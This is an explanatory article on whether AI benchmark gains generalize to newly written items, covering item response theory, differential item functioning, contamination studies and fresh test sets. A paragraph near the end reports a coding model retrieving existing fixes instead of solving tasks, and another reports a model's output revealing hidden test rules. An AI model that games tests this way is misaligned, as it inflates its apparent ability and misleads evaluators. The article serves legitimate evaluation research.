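# Do AI benchmark gains carry over to other test items? Differential item functioning and the design of item pools

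## What a benchmark gain is, and what it means for it to carry over

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers usually announce a new model with its scores on several benchmarks, alongside its predecessor's. If the older model solved 50 of 100 mathematics problems and the new one solves 60, the new model may be better at mathematics, or it may have improved on some of those 100 problems and little else. In the second case, a different 100 problems of the same kind would show a smaller gain or none. A gain carries over when it also appears on other problems of the same kind. Researchers in educational testing have dealt with the same question about pupils for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

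### Items, constructs and the response matrix

An item is a question, task or prompt that a benchmark scores separately, and an item set is the collection of items behind a score. The construct is the ability or disposition that the items are meant to measure, such as arithmetic reasoning or the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers to items that depend on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an illustration. GSM8K's construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to give short answers to word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. GSM8K's developers could have chosen other problems or another answer format and still aimed to measure the same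 construct.

An evaluation produces a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. In the simplest case, each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists the sizes of many such tables. The table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each SWE-bench row stands for a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software through which the model searches files and uses tools, so a gain there may come from a change in the scaffold alone.

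A benchmark score is normally one model's average result across the items. Averaging discards the record of which items the model passed, and whether a gain carries over depends on that record. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example. As a group, 72 models from after June 2024 scored markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 models from before November 2023 had scored on its predecessor, MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro was supposed to be harder. The averages could reflect better models, items that have become too easy to separate models, or contamination, meaning that the items or close copies of them were in the training data. Outsiders often have only the averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks, uses average scores because item-level results were unavailable for many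 of those benchmarks.

### A score as a sample

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and how that sample was chosen affects what we can infer from the score. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME problems is a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew even some of their items at random from a defined set.

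*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that can both be called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The study tested 22 models, and NIST's accompanying notice, *New Report*, compares some of them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator can be confident that one model does better on the benchmark without knowing which is better at similar questions.

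*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a work on validity theory for machine learning, gives the standard condition for generalizing from the sample to the larger set, which is that the evaluation data must be independent of the models. When they are, the average error on the benchmark estimates the expected error on new data. Training on the evaluation data breaks this condition, and enlarging the sample does not restore independence.

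### Item response theory

Average accuracy treats every item alike. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models developed for educational and psychological tests, gives the probability of a pass from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe the classical average as a measure of accuracy and IRT as a measure of ability. They add that a benchmark score is an inference in either case, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test.

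The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives each item a single property, its difficulty *b*. With θ for the ability of the test taker,

P(pass) = σ(θ − b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*:

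P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

A larger *a* makes the chance of a pass rise more steeply around *b*, so the item better separates test takers just below that point from those just above it. The three-parameter model adds a floor *c* to account for guessing, so that P(pass) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). On a multiple-choice item with four options, *c* would be about 0.25.

If an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, then for a model with ability θ = 0 the quantity inside σ is 1.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.75, and the chance of a pass is 0.32. For a model with θ = 1, the quantity is +0.75 and the chance is 0.68. (With a guessing floor of 0.25, the chances would be 0.49 and 0.76.) In the two-parameter model, the quantity inside σ is the logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in logits, so one unit of ability raises it by 1.5 logits on this item. On a much harder item with b = 3 and the same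 discrimination, the same improvement raises the chance of a pass only from about 1% to just under 5%. A real improvement in ability therefore adds more percentage points on some items than on others, and the most on items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

The zero of the ability scale is a convention. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, compares it to the zero of the Celsius scale. Differences between abilities are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1. IRT in this basic form also assumes that all the items measure a single ability and that, once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. AI benchmarks can violate both assumptions.

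### Two gains of ten points

Suppose two models are updated, and each one's score on the same 100 items rises from 50 to 60. Model A's chance of passing rises from 50% to 60% on every item. Model B used to pass 50 of the items every time and fail the other 50 every time. After its update, it always passes ten of the items it used to fail, and its results on the other 90 stay the same.

The difference is somewhat hard to see from one run of each version, because Model A's results also consist of passes and failures. Repeated runs make it clear, since Model A's pass rates are near 60% on every item, while Model B's are all 0% or 100%. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a pupil remembers a question and tires of it, whereas a model that keeps no memory between runs can answer the same item many times independently, which gives a direct estimate of its chance of passing.

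Both models now take a fresh item set, which is 100 new items of the same difficulty that are meant to test the same thing. Model A should again score about 60. Model B's score depends on what the ten items had in common. If the update taught it the answers to those ten items, its score falls back to about 50, because none of them is in the fresh set.

A general gain is the part of an improvement that comes from a change in the construct, and an item-specific gain is the part that belongs to particular items. Model A has made a general gain, and Model B, assuming it merely learned ten answers, has made an item-specific one. The distinction comes from research that uses tests to evaluate treatments, such as teaching programmes. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) uses the psychometric term "impact" for an effect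 on the construct. Impact by definition generalizes to other measures of the same construct, made of different items. An effect on particular items that does not come from impact may not generalize. For an AI model, the treatment is the update to the model.

Real gains are likely to be a mixture of a general improvement and improvements specific to certain items. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, model a treatment's effect on each item as an average effect plus a deviation specific to that item. They applied this model to 24 trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, with 5,313 patients scored by clinicians on a 17-item depression scale. The drugs helped on average, but the standard deviation of the item-level effects was nearly as large as the average effect,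 mainly because the drugs did more for the symptoms in one six-item subscale. A depression scale with a different mix of symptoms could well have shown a noticeably larger or smaller benefit from the same drugs.

The pattern of gains across items does not by itself show whether a gain is general. Model B's ten items might be the ten easiest of those it used to fail. If all the items discriminate very sharply, a modest rise in ability would carry it past exactly those ten and leave its other results unchanged, so its concentrated gain would be general. Ten new passes scattered from the easiest of its old failures to the hardest would be much harder to explain this way. Conversely, an even gain like Model A's can be spurious. If all 100 items require the same unusual answer format and the update taught the model that format, its pass rate may rise on every item with no change in its mathematical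 ability. The gain would then recur on new items in the same format but not on items in a plainer one.

Even the wording of items can change a model's accuracy substantially. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models reworded versions of the items in eight tasks, and compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over the rewordings. They found systematic differences in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task. In the worst cases the gap reached 15 percentage points, with some models scoring higher on the original wording and others lower. A gap of that size is larger than many of the gains developers announce. A new item set is therefore a better test of whether a gain carries over when it keeps the same construct but varies incidental features such as wording and format.

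### Noise, carry-over and real use

Someone who reads about a ten-point gain may want to know whether it is larger than noise, whether it holds on other items that test the same construct, or whether it predicts better performance in real use. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Noise is the most familiar worry, yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The two imaginary models show why a test for noise cannot replace a test of carry-over. If each version of Model A is run once, on average 30 items will change from a failure to a pass and 20 from a pass to a failure. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the gain is not statistically significant by the usual standard. For Model B, ten items changed,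 all from a failure to a pass, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 times. Model B's gain therefore has the stronger statistical support, even though it is the one that may vanish on a new set of items.

The calculation for Model B correctly shows that something about those ten items really changed. But we can conclude that about a tenth of all similar items have changed as well only if the 100 items are independent of the model, and they aren't if the ten changed because the developer trained on them. More items and more runs reduce the noise but don't solve this problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, the opening chapter of the textbook, makes the general point that tighter confidence intervals improve the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of item but don't strengthen the further inference to the construct.

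Predicting performance in real use from a benchmark gain is harder than predicting performance on other test items. The Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a model that scores 95% on medical questions taken from textbooks. Questions in a clinic are noisier and more ambiguous, so the score may not predict whether the model is useful there. A gain on such a benchmark could carry over perfectly to new textbook questions and still make no difference to a doctor. Showing that a gain helps in real use requires evidence from real use or something close to it. Responses to test items are enough to test carry-over, and psychometricians developed most of their item-level methods for that purpose.

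### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test takers of equal ability from two different groups have different chances of passing it. In AI evaluation, the groups may be model families (models that share a developer, a base model or a line of training) or older and newer versions of the same models.

A difference in average scores is not in itself DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, stress that groups with different amounts of the construct will pass items at different rates even when every item works the same way for everyone. Suppose that older models sit at θ = 0 and pass the item from the earlier calculation 32% of the time, while newer models sit at θ = 1 and pass it 68% of the time. The groups differ by 36 points, but there is no DIF because one curve describes both. An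 older model at θ = 1 would also pass 68% of the time. Now suppose that the newer models pass this item 95% of the time, although their results on other items still place them at θ = 1. Their log-odds of passing are then about 2.9, while the curve predicts 0.75. The surplus of roughly 2.2 logits is DIF, an item-specific gain.

The comparison depends on matching the groups by ability, but ability is estimated from items, some of which must work the same way for both groups. Dealing with this circularity is the harder part of the method. Wallin and Huang describe a flagged item as a discrepancy that calls for a look at its content and purpose. A DIF result alone does not show that the item is faulty. A surplus of 2.2 logits might come from contamination or from a quirk of format that the newer models handle better. It might also come from a real skill that this item needs more than its neighbours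 do, in which case part of the gain would carry over to other items that need the same skill.

### Validity as a property of interpretations

When we say that a model has become better at arithmetic because it passed 60 of 100 items, we are interpreting a fact about its performance on those items. In the tradition of the psychologist Samuel Messick, which the Stanford AIMS Lab follows in practice, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the intended interpretation of the scores. The same scores can support one interpretation but not another, so calling a benchmark "valid" is incomplete without a stated purpose.

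The textbook describes an imaginary coding benchmark with items copied from a popular programming-tutorial site. The rankings hardly change between runs, and the benchmark passes every check of internal consistency. But the top models are the ones whose training data included the site, and they have memorized the solutions. Their scores are good evidence that they can reproduce solutions from the site, but worthless as evidence that they can code.

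Denny Borsboom, a critic of Messick's approach, argues that validity is a property of the test itself. He considers a test valid for a construct if the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. The coding benchmark fails by this standard because memorization, rather than coding ability, causes the differences between models. The Stanford AIMS Lab defines validity by this causal standard but uses Messick's method of gathering evidence in practice, because many causal structures can produce the same scores.

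For benchmark gains, the two views have nearly the same requirements. Interpreting a gain as general means claiming that a change in the construct caused the change in the score. That claim needs evidence from outside the original average. The most direct evidence is a second score on items created after the developer trained the model.

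## Testing models on newly written items

To obtain that second score, an evaluator first finds out where the original items' material came from, what instructions the writers had, how reviewers filtered the drafts, and how the items divide between topics and levels of difficulty. Writers then follow the same process to write new items, ideally after developers have finished training every model in the comparison. The evaluator checks that the new items are as hard as the old ones, preferably with a measure that doesn't depend on the models under test, such as people's success rate. All the models then take both sets with the same prompts, tools and scoring rules. The evaluator can compare each model's two scores and, to help judge whether gains carry over, compare the gain from one model to the next on the old items with the gain on the new ones.

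### Falling scores and vanishing gains

Finding that scores drop on the fresh set is different from finding that gains fail to carry over. The table shows scores for an older and a newer model on an original item set, and two hypothetical outcomes for them on a fresh set.

| | Original set | Fresh set, outcome A | Fresh set, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Newer model | 80% | 72% | 70% |
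| Gain | 10 points | 12 points | 0 points |

In outcome A, both models score lower on the fresh set, but the newer one keeps its lead. The fresh items are probably just harder. In outcome B, the older model holds its score and the newer one loses everything it had gained. The average drop is 9 points in A and 5 in B, so someone who looked only at average drops would worry about A instead of B.

The 12-point gain in outcome A doesn't mean that the newer model's advantage grew. The steps from 70% to 80% and from 60% to 72% are both 0.54 logits, so logits are the better unit for comparing gains on sets of unequal difficulty.

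### How large a gap chance can produce

A score on *n* independent items, each with a chance *p* of a pass, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items and 80% accuracy, this is 1.26 percentage points. The difference between scores on two such sets has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.8 points. A model that is equally good at the original and the newly written items will therefore show a gap of up to 3.5 points in either direction about 95% of the time. A drop of 2 points in a single model could easily be due to chance, but a drop of 8 points is far outside that range.

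Testing more models adds only limited evidence. If the new set happens to contain a few more hard items than the old one, nearly every model will score lower on it, so 20 models that all drop by 2 points are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Comparing gains takes even more items. Suppose that, on each of two 1,000-item sets, an update turns 10% of items from failures into passes and 5% from passes into failures. The gain is 5 points on each set, with a standard error of 1.2, and the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 1.7. An evaluator could distinguish a gain that carried over in full from one that vanished, but not a gain of 5 points from a gain of 3. Detecting that two-point difference 80% of the time would take nearly 6,000 items per set, and few benchmarks are that large.

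### The rebuilt image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran this test on two computer-vision benchmarks. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which consists of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Developers had used both benchmarks for almost ten years, tuning many models against the same test images. Many people suspected that the models had come to fit those particular images, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

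For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original, kept the same mix of search keywords, and had two graduate students from the team stand in for the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then picked out the images that fitted each label. The team measured an image's difficulty by its "selection frequency", the share of workers who picked it, and sampled the new images so that the distribution of selection frequencies in each category matched the original's.

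All the models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Their order hardly changed, though, and the new scores followed the old ones almost in a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7% (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2% (ImageNet)

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model, for instance, beat an old method based on random features by 12.8 points on the original set and 22.4 on the new one. If later models had improved through adaptive overfitting, their lead should have shrunk on the new set.

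The slope of 1.69 is partly an effect of the percentage scale, because the best models had little room left to improve on the original CIFAR-10 images. In logits, that lead is 2.3 on the old set and 2.1 on the new. On ImageNet, the best model's lead over AlexNet, a landmark model of the early 2010s, is 1.3 on the old set and 1.2 on the new. By this measure, roughly nine-tenths of each lead carried over to the new set.

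Even the missing tenth need not be overfitting. Recht and colleagues sketch a model close to item response theory, in which each classifier has a skill *s* and the difficulties of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic one. Raising μ lowers every score but leaves the gaps between classifiers unchanged on the scale inside Φ. Raising σ compresses those gaps. An increase in σ from 1 to about 1.2 would be enough to turn a full carry-over into an apparent nine-tenths. The team offers this model only as an illustration.

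Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy dropped because their new images were slightly harder, and they showed that small changes in image selection can have this effect. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, all with correct labels and with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points, respectively. The choice of sampling rule changed scores by about as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

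But the main test set had supposedly matched the original on selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the matching failed. About ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre images, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a strict filter, so a high selection frequency among them was more often accurate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that came up heads every time. Those coins look the same as coins that always land heads, but if you flip them again, only about half will come up heads.

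Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequency again, with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for this bias, they could account for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in model accuracy. Choosing new test items by their pass rate in a small pilot introduces the same kind of bias. The remedy is to measure the chosen items' difficulty again on new data.

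### GSM1k

Developers were not supposed to train image classifiers on the test images, so the classifiers could adapt to those images mainly through the developers' choices. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where benchmark items appear with their answers. To measure how much this had inflated arithmetic scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

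Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each draft without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The team then discarded some of these so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

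Zhang and colleagues were unusually thorough in checking that GSM1k was comparable to GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With only 14 annotators, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of nearly 0.4, so this check rules out a large difference in difficulty but not a modest one. They also tested two language models older than GSM8K, and each did about equally well on both sets. This is evidence that the sets are similarly difficult only if those models could solve enough of the problems to show a difference.

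The largest drops were about 8 points, more than four standard errors. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger gaps (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that memorization partly caused the gaps. But even the models with large gaps can't have relied on memorization alone. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

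Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company took care to shield only its largest model from the test items. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the items. If the smaller models' scores were inflated and the largest model's was not, GSM8K understated the improvement from the smaller models to the largest.

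### Measuring contamination and its effects

A developer who holds the training data can search it for benchmark items, usually by looking for matching strings. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that OpenAI counted an overlap of 13 consecutive words as contamination for GPT-3, and 50 characters for GPT-4. Neither rule detects a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword test items until a string filter no longer flagged them, then trained Llama 2 13B, a mid-sized open model, on the reworded items. Its score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Their own detector finds the training passages closest in meaning to a test item and uses a strong language model to judge whether any of them is the same problem. They used it to find between 8% and 18% of HumanEval, a set of short programming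 problems, in widely used training collections.

Finding a copy of a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. To measure this, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test items of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the uncontaminated level up to about 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so none of the gain carried over.

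Further training on fresh text reduced the effect of a given number of copies, as did a higher sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because a single wrong word can make the rest of a memorized solution go wrong. These models were far too small to solve competition mathematics problems without memorizing them. A large model that can already solve many of the problems might gain much less from having seen them.

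Contamination was still common in late 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the answers. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% and 1%.

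They then recomputed each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment probably exaggerates how much of ERNIE's score came from memorization, because it also removes credit for leaked items that the model could have solved unaided. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so it answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked items. On HumanEval, it passed all of the few items it had not reproduced. The model may have been able to solve most of these problems anyway, or its training data may also have included the items that the probe missed. Testing it on newly written items could show which explanation is right, which the leak rate and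 the adjusted score cannot do.

Contamination distorts a benchmark gain most when it enters between one model version and the next. Qin and colleagues found signs of this in the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output as it worked included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. The same happened on 1 of 63 tasks with the earlier Kimi K3. At least some of the newer model's advantage on those tasks may therefore be item-specific.

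### Fresh mathematics and coding items in 2026

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow, so several recent teams have generated new items from old ones. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method that turns a problem into a specification that reproduces the original answer, then supplies new inputs to create variants. On items from the 2025 AIME contest, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 79.2% to 72.1% on the variants. All 16 models scored lower, but their order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between old and new scores. The drop was about twice as large on items from the 2024 contest, which had circulated for a year longer. This difference persisted when other language models built the variants, so one generator's tendency to produce awkward numbers is unlikely to explain it. The small number of problems weakens these results, since the AIME 2025 figures rest on 30 originals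 and the published confidence interval (4.3 to 9.8 points) covers variation between models but not between problems.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* compared DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks released in May 2026, with the established SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models scored within a 30-point range on SWE-Bench Pro but were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. The article took these differences as a hint that the older benchmark was contaminated. But nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and a weaker model could also score zero because the new tasks were much harder.

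By November, DeepSWE had itself become the familiar benchmark. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 of its tasks and on altered versions from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, but with only 89 tasks that change could easily be due to chance. The drops in each model's score are less likely to be due to chance, although the altered tasks may also be somewhat harder.

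Coding agents can also find answers during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, published by the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, one Claude model retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. Fresh items would not solve this problem if their writers took them from bugs that already had public fixes.

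Few of these comparisons follow a gain from one version of a model to the next. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) comes close to doing so. It fixed the definitions of five benchmarks and then drew 552 new tasks, on which GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Runs that produced no output counted as failures, and part of the gain came from their share falling from 10% with GPT-5.4 to 7% with GPT-5.5. The result shows that the newer model was better on newly drawn tasks, but without both models' scores on the tasks used to build the benchmarks, we can't tell whether the gain was the same size on those.

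*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tracked a model with 4 billion parameters through three rounds of training on problems that the model had proposed itself. The first round appeared to help on the original exam. On a fresh exam of 2,340 items, the starting model answered 8.3% correctly, and the versions after each round answered 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7%. The later gains held up, but the first round's gain of 0.4 points was indistinguishable from zero.

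The original exam's items had been chosen based on the starting model's answers, which is enough to create a false gain. Contamination was not the cause here. A model whose answers vary between attempts will fail some items by chance. If an evaluator builds a test from the items it failed, the same model will score higher on a second attempt without having learned anything. This is called regression to the mean, and it can affect any benchmark whose designers kept the items that an earlier model got wrong.

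### Telling the explanations apart

Recht and colleagues split the gap between an old and a fresh set into parts. In terms of scores, with S for a model's score on a set and E for its expected score on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind, chosen independently of the model, the gap is

S(old) − S(fresh) = [S(old) − E(old)] + [E(old) − E(fresh)] + [E(fresh) − S(fresh)].

Contamination and repeated tuning to one test raise S(old) above E(old). Harder fresh items lower E(fresh), and chance affects both scores. The gap between one model's old and fresh scores shows only the sum of these effects, so evaluators need several models or other evidence to separate them.

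Chance is the easiest explanation for a score drop to deal with, because its likely size can be calculated from the number of items and the drop would not recur on a second new set. If the new items are harder, the scores of all models should fall by similar amounts in logits, including those of models that cannot have seen the old set. Human solve rates help show whether the new items are harder, but they aren't decisive. Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, while models did worse, so items can be harder for models without being harder for people.

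Contamination should affect some models much more than others. The gap between scores on old and new items should be larger for models that can recite the old items and on benchmarks that have circulated for longer. The GSM1k and VeRA studies found these patterns. Repeated tuning to the same test can produce a gap without any recitation, and that gap should grow as developers make more attempts. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on GSM1k. On the image benchmarks, the gap did not grow over a decade of tuning. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this does not rule out a constant loss shared by all the models. To detect one, the original designers would have had to keep a random part of their images secret from the start.

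These signs overlap, and even a gap on a carefully matched set can have more than one explanation. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the GSM1k results are consistent with memorization, imperfect matching, or models having adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes further checking the matching by testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart using only superficial features. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the writers matched those features well.

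The opposite mistake is to treat a narrow gain as general because it carries over to a fresh set. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) trained models on items that had the same content as some of a benchmark's items but different wording. Accuracy on the benchmark's other items, which the models had not seen in any form, rose by up to 22 points, and by 10 or 11 points when the reworded items were about as common as they are in real training data. Accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. These gains would have looked general on a fresh set that closely followed the old recipe, which is a further reason to vary the items' incidental features.

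## How differential item functioning is detected

An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) compares two groups of matched models item by item, using the response matrix the evaluator already has. The alternative, comparing totals on two item sets, doesn't show which items produced a gain, and it requires writing and matching a fresh set, which is slow.

### From two groups to a list of flagged items

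The analyst begins by choosing a reference group, which serves as the baseline, and a focal group, whose results are in question. To study a benchmark gain, the reference group could be older models and the focal group newer ones. Because the analysis compares only these two groups, an item that leaked into the training data of both and helped them equally will show no DIF.

The analyst next needs a measure of ability. The simplest is the total score, or the "rest score", which leaves out the item under study. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar score and compares the two groups' pass rates within each band. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues did this in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, with students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They first removed the students whose scores fell outside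 the chatbots' range, because a band with members of only one group allows no comparison. This can be a serious restriction when studying benchmark gains, because if every newer model outscores every older one, no newer model can be matched with an older one.

Raw gaps in pass rates are a poor guide to which items have DIF. The tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* (Briggs, 2026), written with the AI tool Claude Code, analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. Male students led by 7.6 percentage points on one item, but among students with similar total scores the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Female students led by only 3.1 points on another item, which did show DIF. Male students did slightly better on the whole test, so even a small female lead was unexpected.

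Models with the same score don't necessarily have the same ability, because scores are noisy. If newer models are better on average, and an older and a newer model get the same score on a short test, the older model's score is more likely to be partly due to luck, so its expected ability is lower. Wallin and Huang point out that under the Rasch model, where all items discriminate equally, the total score contains all the information in the responses about ability. Matching on the total is then safe as long as no item has DIF, but this is no longer guaranteed when items differ in discrimination. The problem should be small on a benchmark with several hundred items and larger on one with 30.

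### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied an existing method for combining two-by-two tables to this problem. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, adopted it for detecting DIF. Each band of ability supplies one table of passes and failures. In band *k*, let A and B be the numbers of reference models that pass and fail the item, C and D the same numbers for the focal group, and N the total number of models. The common odds ratio is

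α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k).

One way to detect differential item functioning (DIF) is to estimate the ratio of the reference group's odds of passing an item to the focal group's odds at the same ability. A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a ratio below 1 means the item favours the focal group.

In the following invented example, older models are the reference group and newer models are the focal group. Each band contains ten models from each group.

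| Ability band | Older models passing | Newer models passing | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 × 6 / 20 = 0.60 | 8 × 4 / 20 = 1.60 |
| Middle | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 × 3 / 20 = 0.75 | 5 × 7 / 20 = 1.75 |
| High | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 × 1 / 20 = 0.40 | 2 × 9 / 20 = 0.90 |
| Sum | | | 1.75 | 4.25 |

The common odds ratio, α, is 1.75 / 4.25, or about 0.41. At equal ability, the newer models' odds of passing are about 2.4 times the older models' odds. ETS converts the ratio to its "delta" scale, which is symmetric around zero, with the formula −2.35 × ln(α). The result is about +2.1, and the positive sign means the item favours the focal group. By the ETS conventions, an absolute value under 1 is negligible and one above 1.5 is large.

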